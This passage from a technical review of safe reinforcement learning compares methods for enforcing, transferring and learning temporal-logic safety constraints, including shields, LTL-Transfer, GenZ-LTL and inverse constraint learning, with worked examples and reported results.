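*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem, which arises when the formula includes a task. In its example, an agent must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region forever and never enter a blue one. It also gets ordinary reward in small purple regions. If the agent gets credit for the formula only after a full round, and never completes one by chance, as may happen, it learns to collect the purple rewards and ignore the formula.

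CyclER looks for all the routes through the formula's automaton that count as progress. After each episode, it measures how far the agent got along each route and gives credit for the best one. The agent therefore earns some reward for reaching the red region even if it never reaches the yellow one. Choosing the route after the episode matters because some routes are impossible. One in this example requires the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at the same time, which the automaton can't rule out because it contains no map.

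CyclER doesn't charge a separate cost for each violation. Entering the blue region makes the formula false for good, so the agent loses all further credit for it. The agent maximises its ordinary reward plus λ times this credit. For the underlying credit scheme, Shah and colleagues prove that it will put the formula first if

$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and ε is the gap in credit between the policies that satisfy the formula best and all others. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.05, λ must exceed 2,000. This is the old difficulty with penalties again, since the right weight depends on a gap that the designer doesn't usually know. In practice, Shah and colleagues choose λ by trial and error. They report that CyclER outperformed earlier ways of shaping the reward in three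 continuous control tasks.

### Safety, reward and knowledge compared

| Approach | Knowledge required | Violations during training | Violations after training | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from a game | every transition relevant to the rule | none if the model is correct | none while the shield stays on | little or no loss, often faster learning |
| Robust shield | samples of all actions in all states, plus the possible transitions or their minimum probability | within the limit, with 95% confidence | same | large loss with few samples, small with many |
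| SC2 | all transition probabilities | within the limit | same | not compared with other methods |
| RECREG without a known model | how soon danger shows up | no guarantee until the estimates are accurate | mostly within the limit | often less loss than other methods |
| Barrier functions | simple motion and top speeds | 0.4% and 4.8% in two tasks | no separate figures | clear loss |
| PPO-LTL | cost weights and limits | no guarantee | no guarantee, mixed results | mixed |
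| CyclER | only the formula's automaton | no guarantee | as few as possible, in theory | depends on λ |

(All of these approaches also need a labelling function.)

The column on training matters most if the agent learns in the real world. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time, so a designer may reasonably let the agent crash during training and add a shield afterwards. But the agent may then rely on actions that the shield will block, so training with the shield is probably still better. After training, an agent that has only learned to avoid costs has no separate component to stop its mistakes.

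The comparisons of reward are less reliable because the studies use different tasks and rules. The direct comparison by Zhang and colleagues is a poor test of shielding. A shield with a correct model of the robot and a rule against hitting walls would have prevented practically all wall hits, but their shielded agent hit walls more than agents trained with any other method. The result does show what can happen when a shield doesn't match its environment. In the more careful experiments of Goodall and Belardinelli, shielding did better than methods that adjust a cost weight, both in small environments and in Seaquest.

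### Perfect labels and convenient rules

In nearly all these experiments, the labels come directly from the simulator and are therefore correct. In the first Seaquest experiment, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the game's internal state. A real submarine would need sensors for all of these. If a detector misses 2% of hazards and an agent meets ten hazards per run, the detector will miss at least one in 18% of runs, and even a shield with a 99% safety guarantee offers no protection against the hazards it misses. DreamerV3 with RECREG is a partial exception because it predicts violations from images, but it learns to do so from correct labels.

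The researchers also chose the rules themselves, and picked ones that an agent can follow in their environments. None of the studies gave an agent a rule written by someone who didn't know how the method worked. Some of the rules hardly conflict with the task. In the later Seaquest experiment, one rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver, never run out of oxygen and avoid being hit. DreamerV3 rarely broke this rule even without constraints, because the rule mostly describes good play. The experiments with robust shields, SC2 and RECREG share several tasks and a software library, which some of the same researchers developed.

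## Experiments on reusing constraints across tasks and environments

A formula can often be reused in a new task or environment almost unchanged, but much of what enforces it has to be recomputed or relearned. In simulations, agents trained on 50 formulas, or on short "reach this, avoid that" exercises, have followed many formulas they had never seen, with few or no violations. However, these agents had perfect labels, and most of the tests changed the formula but not the environment. None compared LTL with another constraint format.

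### What carries over and what doesn't

People use "constraint transfer" for four rather different situations.

| What changes | Example | Reused | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | The water tank should now save water instead of energy | formula, labelling function, model, shield | policy |
| The environment | A smaller tank replaces the old one | formula, apart from any numbers in it | model, shield and usually the policy; the labelling function needs checking |
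| The rule, after training | A cleaning robot must now stay out of the kitchen | labelling function, model, learned skills | automaton, shield (if any), choice of skills |
| The rule's parameters, during operation | A robot discovers obstacles as it drives | labelling function, model, policy, precomputed shields | the combined shield, at every change |

Constraints are easiest to reuse when only the reward changes, and this case hardly needs an experiment. The game from which Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield contains no rewards, so the same shield works for any reward. A penalty does not carry over this way, because if all rewards double, the penalty must double too, from over 200 to over 400 in the first tank example. A budget for expected cost carries over better, since the budget can stay the same while training finds a new weight.

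### Why one format might help

A formula refers to labels, not to the states of one particular environment. In a 9x9 grid, a list of forbidden cells and the formula G(not bomb) can both specify that an agent must avoid the bombs. If the bombs move, the list has to be changed, but the formula remains correct as long as the labelling function still labels the bombs correctly.

Formulas are also easy to combine. A designer can add a rule by joining it to the existing ones with "and", which leaves the meaning of the old rules unchanged. If the rules are instead penalties in a single reward, each new penalty can shift the balance between the others, so the designer may have to retune the weights.

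One program can translate every LTL formula into an automaton, and one learning algorithm can train an agent on the product of each automaton with the environment, so nobody has to design a separate reward for each task. This is useful because there are so many possible tasks. With 12 atomic propositions, there are 12 × 2^11 = 24,576 tasks that require an agent to reach one proposition and avoid some subset of the others, even before counting other kinds of task.

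Some of this reusability is not specific to temporal logic. A cost function can also refer to labels, so a cumulative cost constraint applies equally well after the bombs are moved. LTL has the clearest advantage for rules that depend on the past, because the automaton supplies the required memory automatically. Formulas are simple to combine with "and", but two shields that each work alone can leave an agent with no permitted action when they run together.

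### A tank half the size

Suppose a 50-litre tank replaces the 100-litre tank from the shielding experiments, while the pump, pipes and valve stay the same. In the formula, G(level < 100) becomes G(level < 50). The rules about running dry and switching the valve too often need no change.

The designer then recomputes the shield. Opening the valve may still add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the highest safe level for opening it drops from 93 litres to 43 (43 + 6 = 49). The 4-litre threshold for closing the valve does not change, since it depends only on the outflow.

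The old shield's output is a map of the levels at which the valve may open. If only this map were reused, it would permit opening at 48 litres, and the small tank could be full one second later. The map combines the rule with its consequences in the old tank, whereas the formula contains only the rule, so a program can use it to work out the consequences in the new tank.

But the program also needs a correct model. If the new tank has a stronger pump that delivers up to 3 litres per second, opening the valve may add 9 litres, so it is safe only when the tank holds at most 40 litres. If the designer updates the capacity but not the pump rate, the shield permits opening the valve at 43 litres, after which the level may reach 52.

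One could also write the rule as G(not overfull) and have the labelling function compare the level with the capacity. The formula would then stay the same when the capacity changes, but someone would still have to enter the new capacity in the labelling function.

The policy may not carry over either. An agent trained on the large tank might have learned to keep the level near 70 litres. In the small tank, the shield would keep this agent safe by repeatedly overriding its actions, so it would make sense to retrain the agent.

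### Early work: transferring goals

*Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) uses temporal logic to decide whether two tasks are similar enough to share experience. In the first task, a robot in a 9x9 grid had to reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 time units, and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 time units. In the second task, the regions were elsewhere and the robot had to stay in the green one for at least 5 time units. The robot didn't know any of this at first. It received 100 points for completing the task and −10 otherwise.

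Xu and Topcu used an algorithm that inferred a formula with time windows for each of two tasks by comparing successful with unsuccessful runs. Successes were rare, with 46 in the first 10,000 runs of one task and 19 in the other. Both formulas had the same structure, "at some point stay in one region, and later reach another", so the program could match the regions and clocks of the two tasks and copy the learned value of each action from one task to the other. They report that tracking the formula's clocks and stages made learning up to ten times more sample-efficient, and that copying the learned values gave up to another factor of ten.

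The formulas in this example contained only goals, and the reported benefit was faster learning, not fewer violations. Approximate copying is fairly harmless for goals because further training can correct the errors. In the second task, for example, the inferred yellow region was close to the true region but not identical. If the region were a hazard, a boundary off by one cell could send the robot into it.

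### Reusing skills without breaking a ban

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *LTL-Transfer*, tested rules that contain bans. Their agent moves through 19x19 maps inspired by the game Minecraft, with nine types of objects. One of their examples is

F wood and ((not wood) U axe)

Suppose an agent must collect wood, but not before it has an axe, and it has learned to fetch each as a separate task. Fetching the axe first and then the wood can still break this constraint, because the agent's path to the axe may lead through a cell with wood.

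LTL-Transfer deals with this by recording what each skill avoids on the way:

1. An existing algorithm learns policies for 50 training formulas, with a separate policy for each state of a formula's automaton.
2. The program runs each policy from every cell of the map and counts which transitions of the automaton it triggers. From these it builds skills, each of which has a condition that remains true on the way and an event that ends it.
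3. For a new formula, the program builds the automaton and deletes all transitions for which it has no suitable skill.
4. The agent follows one of the remaining paths through the automaton and always picks the skill most likely to succeed. If there is no path, it doesn't start.

The third step has two versions. The strict version accepts a skill only if everything it allows, on the way and at the end, fits the new transition. The relaxed version also accepts skills that might cause a different transition, as long as that transition can't make the formula impossible to satisfy. The relaxed version solved more tasks.

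Liu and colleagues tested the agent on 500 new formulas, 100 for each of five types. It satisfied over 90% of them and never irrecoverably violated a prohibition. LTL2Action, which uses a neural network to encode the formula, violated formulas about as often as an agent that moved at random. However, LTL2Action was trained on the same 50 formulas as the agent, and Liu and colleagues say such networks usually need orders of magnitude more training formulas.

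The 90% overall success rate also overstates how well the agent handled bans. Three of the five types contain no bans, so no mistake can make them impossible to satisfy, and the agent was nearly perfect on these. If it solved all 300 of them, it would need to solve only 75% of the other 200 to reach 90% overall.

The method also covers only "co-safe" formulas, which a finite trace can satisfy regardless of what happens afterward. This excludes G(not lava). Every ban in these experiments ended at some event, such as picking up the axe. The agent reused its skills on the map where it had learned them, so the tests changed the rule but not the environment.

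Liu and colleagues demonstrated the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had learned in simulation to take a book to one desk and juice to another. They then listed ten new tasks and expected the robot to complete eight, all of them sequences without bans, such as delivering the book and then the juice to the same desk. The other two tasks contained bans. One required the robot to fetch the book without first touching the juice or either desk. It had learned to reach the book while avoiding one desk, but not while avoiding the juice as well, so it refused the task. The refusal was correct, but the robot never completed a new task with a ban.

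### One subgoal at a time

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, also included rules with "always". Their method, GenZ-LTL, translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if the trace keeps returning to certain automaton states, and can therefore also represent liveness. At each stage, the program looks up which labels lead towards acceptance and which make it impossible. The agent receives one of the useful labels to reach and all the harmful ones to avoid, but never the whole formula.

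Take the rule "don't enter green until you reach blue, and from then on don't enter yellow until you reach magenta":

(not green) U (blue and ((not yellow) U magenta))

The agent must reach blue while avoiding green, then reach magenta while avoiding yellow. It trains on randomly drawn tasks of this kind, so a new formula is a new sequence of familiar tasks.

The method treats the "avoid" part as a strict constraint. Let h(s) be positive if the state s is unsafe, and zero or negative otherwise. While the ordinary value function adds up rewards, a second one estimates the worst value of h on the rest of the run:

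$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The policy is trained to keep this value at or below zero wherever possible. A weight λ balances safety against reward, as in other penalty methods, but here λ depends on the state, so it can be large near a hazard and small elsewhere.

The other main idea is to remove the label names from the policy's input. The simulated robot has a distance sensor for each colour. The program reduces the readings to two sets before passing them to the policy. One set contains the distances to the target, and the other contains the distance in each direction to the nearest thing to avoid. "Avoid green" and "avoid magenta" therefore give the policy the same kind of input. Passing on the raw readings instead would also require a code for the exercise, which would need 20 bits for four colours and 1,034 bits for ten. This method requires the same kind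 of sensor for every label, which is reasonable for coloured regions but not for a rule that combines a wall with a low battery.

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four other methods for following new LTL formulas. One environment was a 7x7 grid with 12 letters, and the other was an open area with coloured zones. The letters and zones were placed at random. The table gives averages for the more complex formulas, four in each environment, with five training runs per method and 100 test runs for each.

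| Method | Grid: success | Grid: violations | Zones: success | Zones: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 24% | 20% | 12% | 17% |
| GCRL-LTL | 65% | 11% | 70% | 9% |
| DeepLTL | 76% | 1% | 87% | 3% |
| RAD-embeddings | 82% | 7% | 70% | 0% |
| GenZ-LTL | 95% | 0% | 98% | 1% |

The remaining runs neither satisfied nor violated the formula. RAD-embeddings had practically no violations in the zones but left about 30% of the tasks unfinished, so a low violation rate alone doesn't show that an agent has mastered a rule.

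In another test, the rule never expired. For example, the agent had to keep visiting blue and green forever and never touch yellow or magenta. Guo and colleagues let these runs last ten times as long as in training, which means 750 steps in the grid and 10,000 in the zones. They counted how many runs broke the "never" part:

| Method | Grid, three formulas | Zones, three formulas |
|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 0%, 0%, 0% | 7%, 3%, 3% |
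| DeepLTL | 4%, 9%, 9% | 39%, 38%, 13% |
| GCRL-LTL | 18%, 30%, 30% | 37%, 40%, 14% |

This is the best evidence so far that a trained agent can follow a new safety rule without further training, but it is far from a guarantee. If the risk per step is constant, a 7% chance of at least one violation over 10,000 steps becomes 52% over 100,000.

Guo and colleagues also changed the environment after training by varying the size of the zones and the number of zones per colour, from one to five. Every method got worse as the space became more crowded, but GenZ-LTL kept the highest success rate and the lowest violation rate. The robot and its sensors stayed the same, so this is a fairly mild change of environment.

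It's less clear what these results show about the format, because all five methods start from LTL formulas or the corresponding automata, so the comparison doesn't test whether another format would do worse. The four methods compared with GenZ-LTL also don't treat safety as a separate constraint in training, which probably explains part of the gap. A version of GenZ-LTL without the simplified sensor readings was still safer than DeepLTL, which fits this explanation.

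Guo and colleagues suspect that new formulas are hard to follow mainly because labels can combine in many ways, not because of the formulas' structure. If so, the logic mainly serves to turn a complicated rule into a short list of things to reach and avoid, and the agent then relies on a general skill at avoiding things. Their formulas don't use the operator X, so the experiments include no rule like "never stay on a bomb for three consecutive steps".

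### A safe skill and a fast skill for each goal

*Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition* (Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2026) trains two policies for each goal: a direct policy that takes the shortest route and ignores hazards, and a safe policy that avoids every labelled region except the goal. The method, Safe-Comp, follows the direct policy until its next step would violate the safety constraint, then switches to the safe policy until the danger has passed.

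The program follows a new formula without further training by combining the learned action values. For "reach A or B", it takes the larger of the two values for each action. It then searches for the shortest route through the formula's automaton and the map together.

The transfer included safety rules such as "never hit an obstacle". In one example, an agent in a grid of nine rooms had to reach the top right room while avoiding a region in the top left. The shortest permitted path took 25 steps, the safe policy 30 and the combination 28. In another example, the agent had to avoid one region at all times and visit either of two others before a final goal. It chose the shorter option, which took 37 steps, at least 20 fewer than the alternative.

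However, these are individual runs, and Chen and colleagues report no violation rates or comparisons with other methods. They claim safety only for a static, deterministic environment and a safe policy without dead ends or loops. Under these conditions, a program can check a route before the agent takes it. The regions to reach and to avoid must also be clearly separated, because the safe policy doesn't learn to avoid one part of a connected area while heading for another. They advise users to design their labels accordingly, which limits the rules users can carry over to an existing set of labels.

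### Rules that change during operation

A robot in an unknown building can't know in advance which places to avoid. Each time it sees a new obstacle, its safety rule gains another condition, which its shield must also enforce. Computing a new shield from scratch may take too long, and preparing one for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, build shields in two stages. The designer lists basic rules of the form "always stay within this set of states", and a program computes a shield for each one before the robot starts. During operation, the current rule consists of some of these basic rules joined by "and", and the program combines the corresponding shields.

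The simplest way to combine shields is to permit only the actions that every shield permits, but this can leave the robot with no action even when each shield is correct. At a junction, for example, one shield may permit only a left turn because of an obstacle on the right, while another permits only a right turn because of an obstacle on the left. The program therefore removes such dead ends with the same procedure that computes a shield from scratch. The procedure runs faster here because the individual shields have already excluded most of the dangerous actions.

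In the experiments, a simulated vehicle saw only a square area around itself. On the coarsest grid, the program divided this area into 400 cells (20 × 20), each of which might contain an obstacle. Corsi and colleagues needed 400 basic shields for this grid, compared with 2^400 if they had prepared one for each arrangement of obstacles. Preparing the basic shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on cell size.

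They then tested the shields on 70 random navigation tasks. On average, an update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. That may still be too slow, because the simulated vehicle acts every 0.1 seconds. A real one would have to slow down or keep using an older shield until the update finishes.

Switching shields is also risky, since the robot may be in a state where the new shield has no safe action. Corsi and colleagues solve this by treating everything outside the visible area as an obstacle. The old shield can then always keep the robot inside the area it has already seen, and it stays in use until the new one can take over. They prove that this is safe if the obstacles don't move and the model of the vehicle is correct.

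They report a safety rate of 100%, which follows from the proof, and give no separate table of violations. The tradeoff is that the robot sometimes got stuck. The experiments used only rules about where the vehicle may be. Timing and ordering rules would first have to be converted into rules of this kind by adding the automaton's state to the vehicle's state.

Some changes to a constraint can't be safe, however good the method is. If the permitted level of a tank drops from 100 to 50 litres while the tank holds 80, the tank immediately violates the new rule. The designer has to announce the change early enough for the level to fall, or write the rule so that it takes effect later.

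### When the labels no longer fit

A formula reused on a different robot can look correct but no longer keep people safe. For example, the rule G(near → slow), with "slow" defined as less than 1 metre per second, may be sensible for a robot that weighs 10 kilograms. A 500-kilogram robot moving at the same speed has 50 times the kinetic energy and can crush someone's foot, even though the formula is unchanged and every label is technically correct.

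A detector can also fail in the new environment. If it learned to recognise people in daylight, it may miss them at night, and the robot will drive past them at full speed without the monitor recording a violation. A violation count that uses the same detector will miss these cases too, so evaluators need an independent check, such as having people review recordings. The experiments above don't test for detector failure because their labels come from the simulator. Constraints learned from demonstrations have the same problem if they depend on labels.

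### When nobody can follow the rule

A rule that is easy to follow in one environment may be impossible to follow in another. For example, if the new tank holds only 7 litres, opening the valve is safe only below 1 litre, because it may add 6 litres. But if the valve is closed at exactly 1 litre, the tank may be dry one second later. At that level, the worst case breaks one of the rules whether the controller opens or closes the valve, which isn't obvious from the formula alone.

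A program that computes a shield will detect the problem before anyone switches on the pump, because it will find no state from which the controller can guarantee that the constraint holds. Someone then has to install a weaker pump, shorten the three-second rule or give up on this tank.

An agent without a model of its environment has to try a subgoal to find out whether it can be reached. Guo and colleagues tested this with a rule that forbids yellow until the agent reaches either magenta or a place that is both blue and green. They arranged the zones so that blue and green were close together but didn't overlap. The other methods mostly got stuck looking for the overlap. GenZ-LTL gives up after a time limit based on how long subgoals took in training, and then heads for magenta. It avoids yellow throughout, so the failed attempt delays the agent but doesn't break the rule.

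This works because the rule offers a second option. If yellow zones completely surround the agent, it has nothing to switch to. Since GenZ-LTL plans only one subgoal ahead, it may also run out of options when a better plan would have worked. Guo and colleagues therefore point out that a failure doesn't prove the rule is impossible to satisfy.

### When the formula is too unfamiliar

Agents that receive an encoding of the whole formula, or of a long sequence of subgoals, tend to do worse on formulas unlike those in their training. In the coloured zones, Guo and colleagues compared four simpler formulas with the four more complex ones from the table above. The success rate of RAD-embeddings fell from 94% to 70%, and that of DeepLTL from 91% to 87%. GenZ-LTL's fell only from 99% to 98%, presumably because even a long formula consists of subtasks it has already learned.

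DeepLTL and LTL-Transfer fail in different ways, which matters for safety. On one of the complex formulas, DeepLTL broke the rule in 12% of runs, with no warning beforehand. LTL-Transfer first checks its skills against the new formula and refuses if none fits. A designer who expects unusual rules may prefer an agent that refuses too often to one that fails without warning.

Whatever the method, an agent can't follow a rule about something it can't perceive. As Guo and colleagues note, an agent with sensors only for blue can't learn to find or avoid a randomly placed green region. A new rule that uses existing labels may need no training, but a rule with a new label needs at least a new detector.

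## Experiments that learn the constraint from demonstrations or feedback

Almost every agent so far received its safety rule from a person. An algorithm can also infer the rule from people who already follow it, which is useful if they can't state it exactly. In simulations, such algorithms recover simple limits fairly accurately and some ordering rules approximately. However, the same demonstrations usually fit many different constraints, and a wrong choice may go unnoticed until the agent tries a new task.

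### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains observed behaviour. Inverse constraint learning assumes that the reward is known and infers the constraints that keep demonstrators from collecting more of it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The reward favours reaching the goal quickly, and the lower bridge is the shorter route, but an expert always takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower bridge. The simulator doesn't include the lion, but an agent trained in it can still learn to stay off the lower bridge, because the expert's choice of the slower route suggests a reason to avoid the faster one.

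The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train an agent on the reward alone.
2. Compare its behaviour with the demonstrations, and look for something that would pay and that the agent does often but the demonstrators never do.
3. Forbid or penalise it.
4. Retrain the agent under the new constraint.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the agent behaves much like the demonstrators.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the goal as a constraint under which a reward-maximising agent would produce the expert's trajectories.

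Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that demonstrators are good but not perfect at maximising reward. In an environment without randomness, the probability of a trajectory ξ under a constraint C is then

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if } C \text{ permits } \xi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

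where R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all trajectories that C permits. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the choice of constraint only affects Z(C), as long as it permits every demonstration. The algorithm therefore looks for a constraint that forbids trajectories people would otherwise be likely to take.

Suppose people who knew of no constraint would take the lower bridge 60% of the time. Forbidding the bridge leaves 40% of the probability, so each remaining trajectory becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely. If ten demonstrators all avoid the bridge, forbidding it raises the likelihood of the data by a factor of 2.5^10, or about 9,500. Forbidding a field that people would cross 1% of the time raises the likelihood by a factor of only 1.1.

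But if even one demonstrator crosses the lower bridge, the algorithm can't forbid crossing it, because the constraint has to permit every demonstration. Scobee and Sastry list this as a limitation, since recordings of real behaviour often include a few violations.

### Why the answer isn't unique

An agent moves on a grid with five columns and four rows, one cell at a time and never diagonally. It starts in cell (1,2), written as (column, row), and has to reach (5,2). The direct route along row 2 takes four steps. All demonstrators instead take six steps and pass above or below (3,2), so this cell is almost certainly forbidden.

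The demonstrations don't show which cells in row 4 are forbidden. Any route through the row takes at least eight steps, so an efficient demonstrator never enters it either way. Each of its five cells may be permitted or forbidden, so 2^5 = 32 constraints fit the demonstrations equally well. The choice among them doesn't matter as long as the goal is (5,2). But if the next goal is (3,4), an agent with the most permissive constraint may drive into a forbidden area, while an agent with the strictest one can't complete a task that may be harmless.

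Less efficient demonstrators would be more informative here. With a reward of −1 per step, the formula above makes a given eight-step route e^−2 (about 14%) as likely as a given six-step route. After enough demonstrations, the absence of such eight-step routes is evidence of a ban. With a reward of −5 per step, the figure drops to about 0.005%, and no realistic number of demonstrations would show whether the routes are banned.

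The algorithm therefore needs a way to choose between candidates. Likelihood alone is a bad criterion because forbidding more trajectories can only reduce Z(C), so the constraint that forbids everything nobody demonstrated always gets the best score. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most probability, and stopping when the next one would hardly improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the same trade-off as a penalty on the size of the constraint. Preferring small constraints is reasonable, but it favours permitting behaviour in doubtful cases, so it leaves row 4 open in the example.

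### From forbidden cells to a neural cost function

Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm in a 9x9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The agents moved from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and hidden rules forbade certain cells, moves and types of ground. The constraints the algorithm found matched the true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading to the bottom right would rarely make. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a stopping rule that accepted small improvements, the algorithm fitted the data closely but added many false constraints.

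They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm divided the floor into cells one foot wide and learned the reward from people who had crossed the same space without the obstacle. It detected the obstacle but missed some of the cells it covered, and wrongly marked three other cells as forbidden.

Checking every state separately is impossible if a robot's state consists of 113 numbers. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden cells with a neural network ζ, which takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). They train it with the gradient

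$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \zeta(\text{demonstration } i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla \log \zeta(\text{agent's trajectory } j)$$

The first term raises the network's output for what the demonstrators did, and the second lowers it for what the agent currently does. Where the demonstrators and the agent behave alike, the terms cancel. Another term favours outputs near 1, to keep the learned constraint as permissive as possible. The agent then retrains with 1 − ζ as its cost and a very small budget.

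In the main experiments, a simulated "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" earned reward for covering distance. Both moved more easily backwards than forwards, but a hidden rule prohibited positions below −3. With the learned constraint, they matched the demonstrators' performance. In a smaller experiment, the method also stopped an agent from stepping back and forth on one reward tile when it was supposed to complete laps. A variant based on GAIL, an imitation algorithm, did equally well in all these tests.

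The two methods differed only when Anwar and colleagues reused the ant's constraints for two other robots, a point robot that had to move in a circle and an ant with two disabled legs. Agents with their constraint again reached expert level. Agents with the GAIL-based constraint never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than agents without any constraint, even though those agents' runs ended as soon as they broke the rule. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the GAIL-based constraint forbade too much. This had not mattered in the original task, just as a needless ban on row 4 does not matter while the goal is (5,2).

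These transfer tests were rather easy because the hidden rule was a single threshold. The network computes a cost from a single state and action, so it can't represent timing rules unless the state includes a timer.

### A decision tree that turns into a formula

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) learn a constraint that people can read. The tree is "one-class" because it needs only examples of acceptable behaviour. For each feature of the data, such as speed or distance to a hazard, the program estimates where the demonstrated values cluster. It splits the data along the feature that best separates the values, then splits each part the same way. The resulting boxes enclose the demonstrated behaviour, and anything outside them counts as a violation.

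In their introductory example, an agent crosses a square from the lower left to the upper right, around a forbidden area. The tree yields two boxes, which translate into six forbidden conditions, such as "x is below 0.1". An agent then trains under all six, and the program deletes those that the agent rarely triggers. One condition remains, which in temporal logic becomes

G(not (0.1 < x < 0.7 and y > 0.3))

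Baert and colleagues argue that a real constraint forbids something that would increase the agent's reward, so a condition the agent rarely triggers is probably an accident of the data. Deleting such conditions shortens the formula, but it also removes real bans on places that the current task gives the agent no reason to visit, such as row 4 in the grid.

For their main test, they trained a simulated robot with the true constraint and used its runs as demonstrations. The robot was either a "Point" or a "Car", and it had to avoid hazards while driving to a goal or pushing a box there. Agents with the learned formula came close to the demonstrating agent in both reward and true cost. An earlier neural method, from a team that included the same researchers, failed to find a satisfactory policy. They then reused the formulas for other robots and tasks:

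| Formula learned from | Used for | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | Point, goal | 13.9 ± 1.7 | 27.9 ± 5.0 |
| Car, goal | Point, goal | 12.2 ± 3.6 | 41.0 ± 8.0 |
| Point, push | Point, goal | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 4.5 ± 1.7 |
| Car, goal | Car, goal | 15.1 ± 3.1 | 33.7 ± 5.3 |
| Point, goal | Car, goal | 4.9 ± 2.1 | 35.1 ± 11.6 |
| Point, push | Point, push | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 26.2 ± 7.3 |
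| Point, goal | Point, push | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 54.5 ± 16.7 |

The formula from the pushing task was so strict that the Point robot reached hardly any goals with it. The formula from the driving task was too loose for the pushing task and doubled the cost on it. Transfer between robots worked better, but mainly from Car to Point. The true cost stayed well above zero even without transfer, partly because the demonstrating agent was imperfect.

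Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of cars on German highways. Agents with these rules collided and left the road less often than ordinary agents, and did better than agents with a hand-designed reward that penalised both. However, one learned rule forbids speeds below 20.67, which is about 74 kilometres per hour if the unit is metres per second. That suits free-flowing traffic, but in a traffic jam every safe speed would break the rule.

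### A known rule with unknown numbers

Sometimes a person knows the form of a rule but not its numerical values. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) starts from a template such as G(not (speed > u)) and learns the limit u while the agent trains.

The process begins with ten safe and ten unsafe runs. A search program finds the numbers for the formula that best separate the two groups, and an agent trains under that formula. An expert then labels 50 of the agent's runs as safe or unsafe, the program refits the numbers to all labels so far, and the agent retrains. The loop ends when more than 90% of the agent's runs are safe, or more than 75% in the hardest task. On average, the three tasks took nine, 17 and six rounds, or about 470, 870 and 320 labelled runs.

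Yifru and Baheri also trained agents with the true formula, so this is one of the few direct tests of how much worse agents do when the constraint is learned. The table gives reward and violating steps per episode, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Numbers to learn | No constraint | True formula | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle between two boundaries | 2 | 111.3 / 390.3 | 54.9 / 1.4 | 57.0 / 8.4 |
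| Reach goals among eight hazards | 16 | 28.2 / 48.8 | 11.5 / 4.9 | 16.5 / 24.3 |
| Run without exceeding a speed limit | 1 | 10,371 / 957.6 | 2,676 / 1.7 | 2,115 / 0.6 |

The paper says that its method performs much like training with the true formula. That is fair for the first and last tasks, relative to training without a constraint. In the task with hazards, however, agents trained with the learned formula had half as many violations as unconstrained agents and five times as many as agents trained with the true formula. The learned formula places one hazard about 0.6 units from its true position. The hazards have a radius of 0.4, so an agent could drive through the middle of the real one without violating the learned formula.

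The learned speed limit is 3.35 and the true one is 3.21, yet the learned formula classified every test run correctly. No test run can therefore have had a top speed between the two limits. An agent that goes as fast as the learned limit allows would run at these untested speeds and break the true limit. In this experiment, agents with the learned limit earned less reward than those with the true limit and rarely broke the true limit, so the error did no visible harm.

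The labels were also unrealistically accurate. A program labeled the runs in place of an expert by checking each one against the true formula, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when a person mislabels some runs.

In *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2023) had earlier used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the structure of the formula as well. They started with 1,000 labelled traces. A run counted as safe only if it also reached a goal in time, and the share of unsafe runs fell from 73.2% to 1.2% in a 6x6 grid and from 91.4% to 11.1% in a 10x10 grid.

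### A free-form temporal formula

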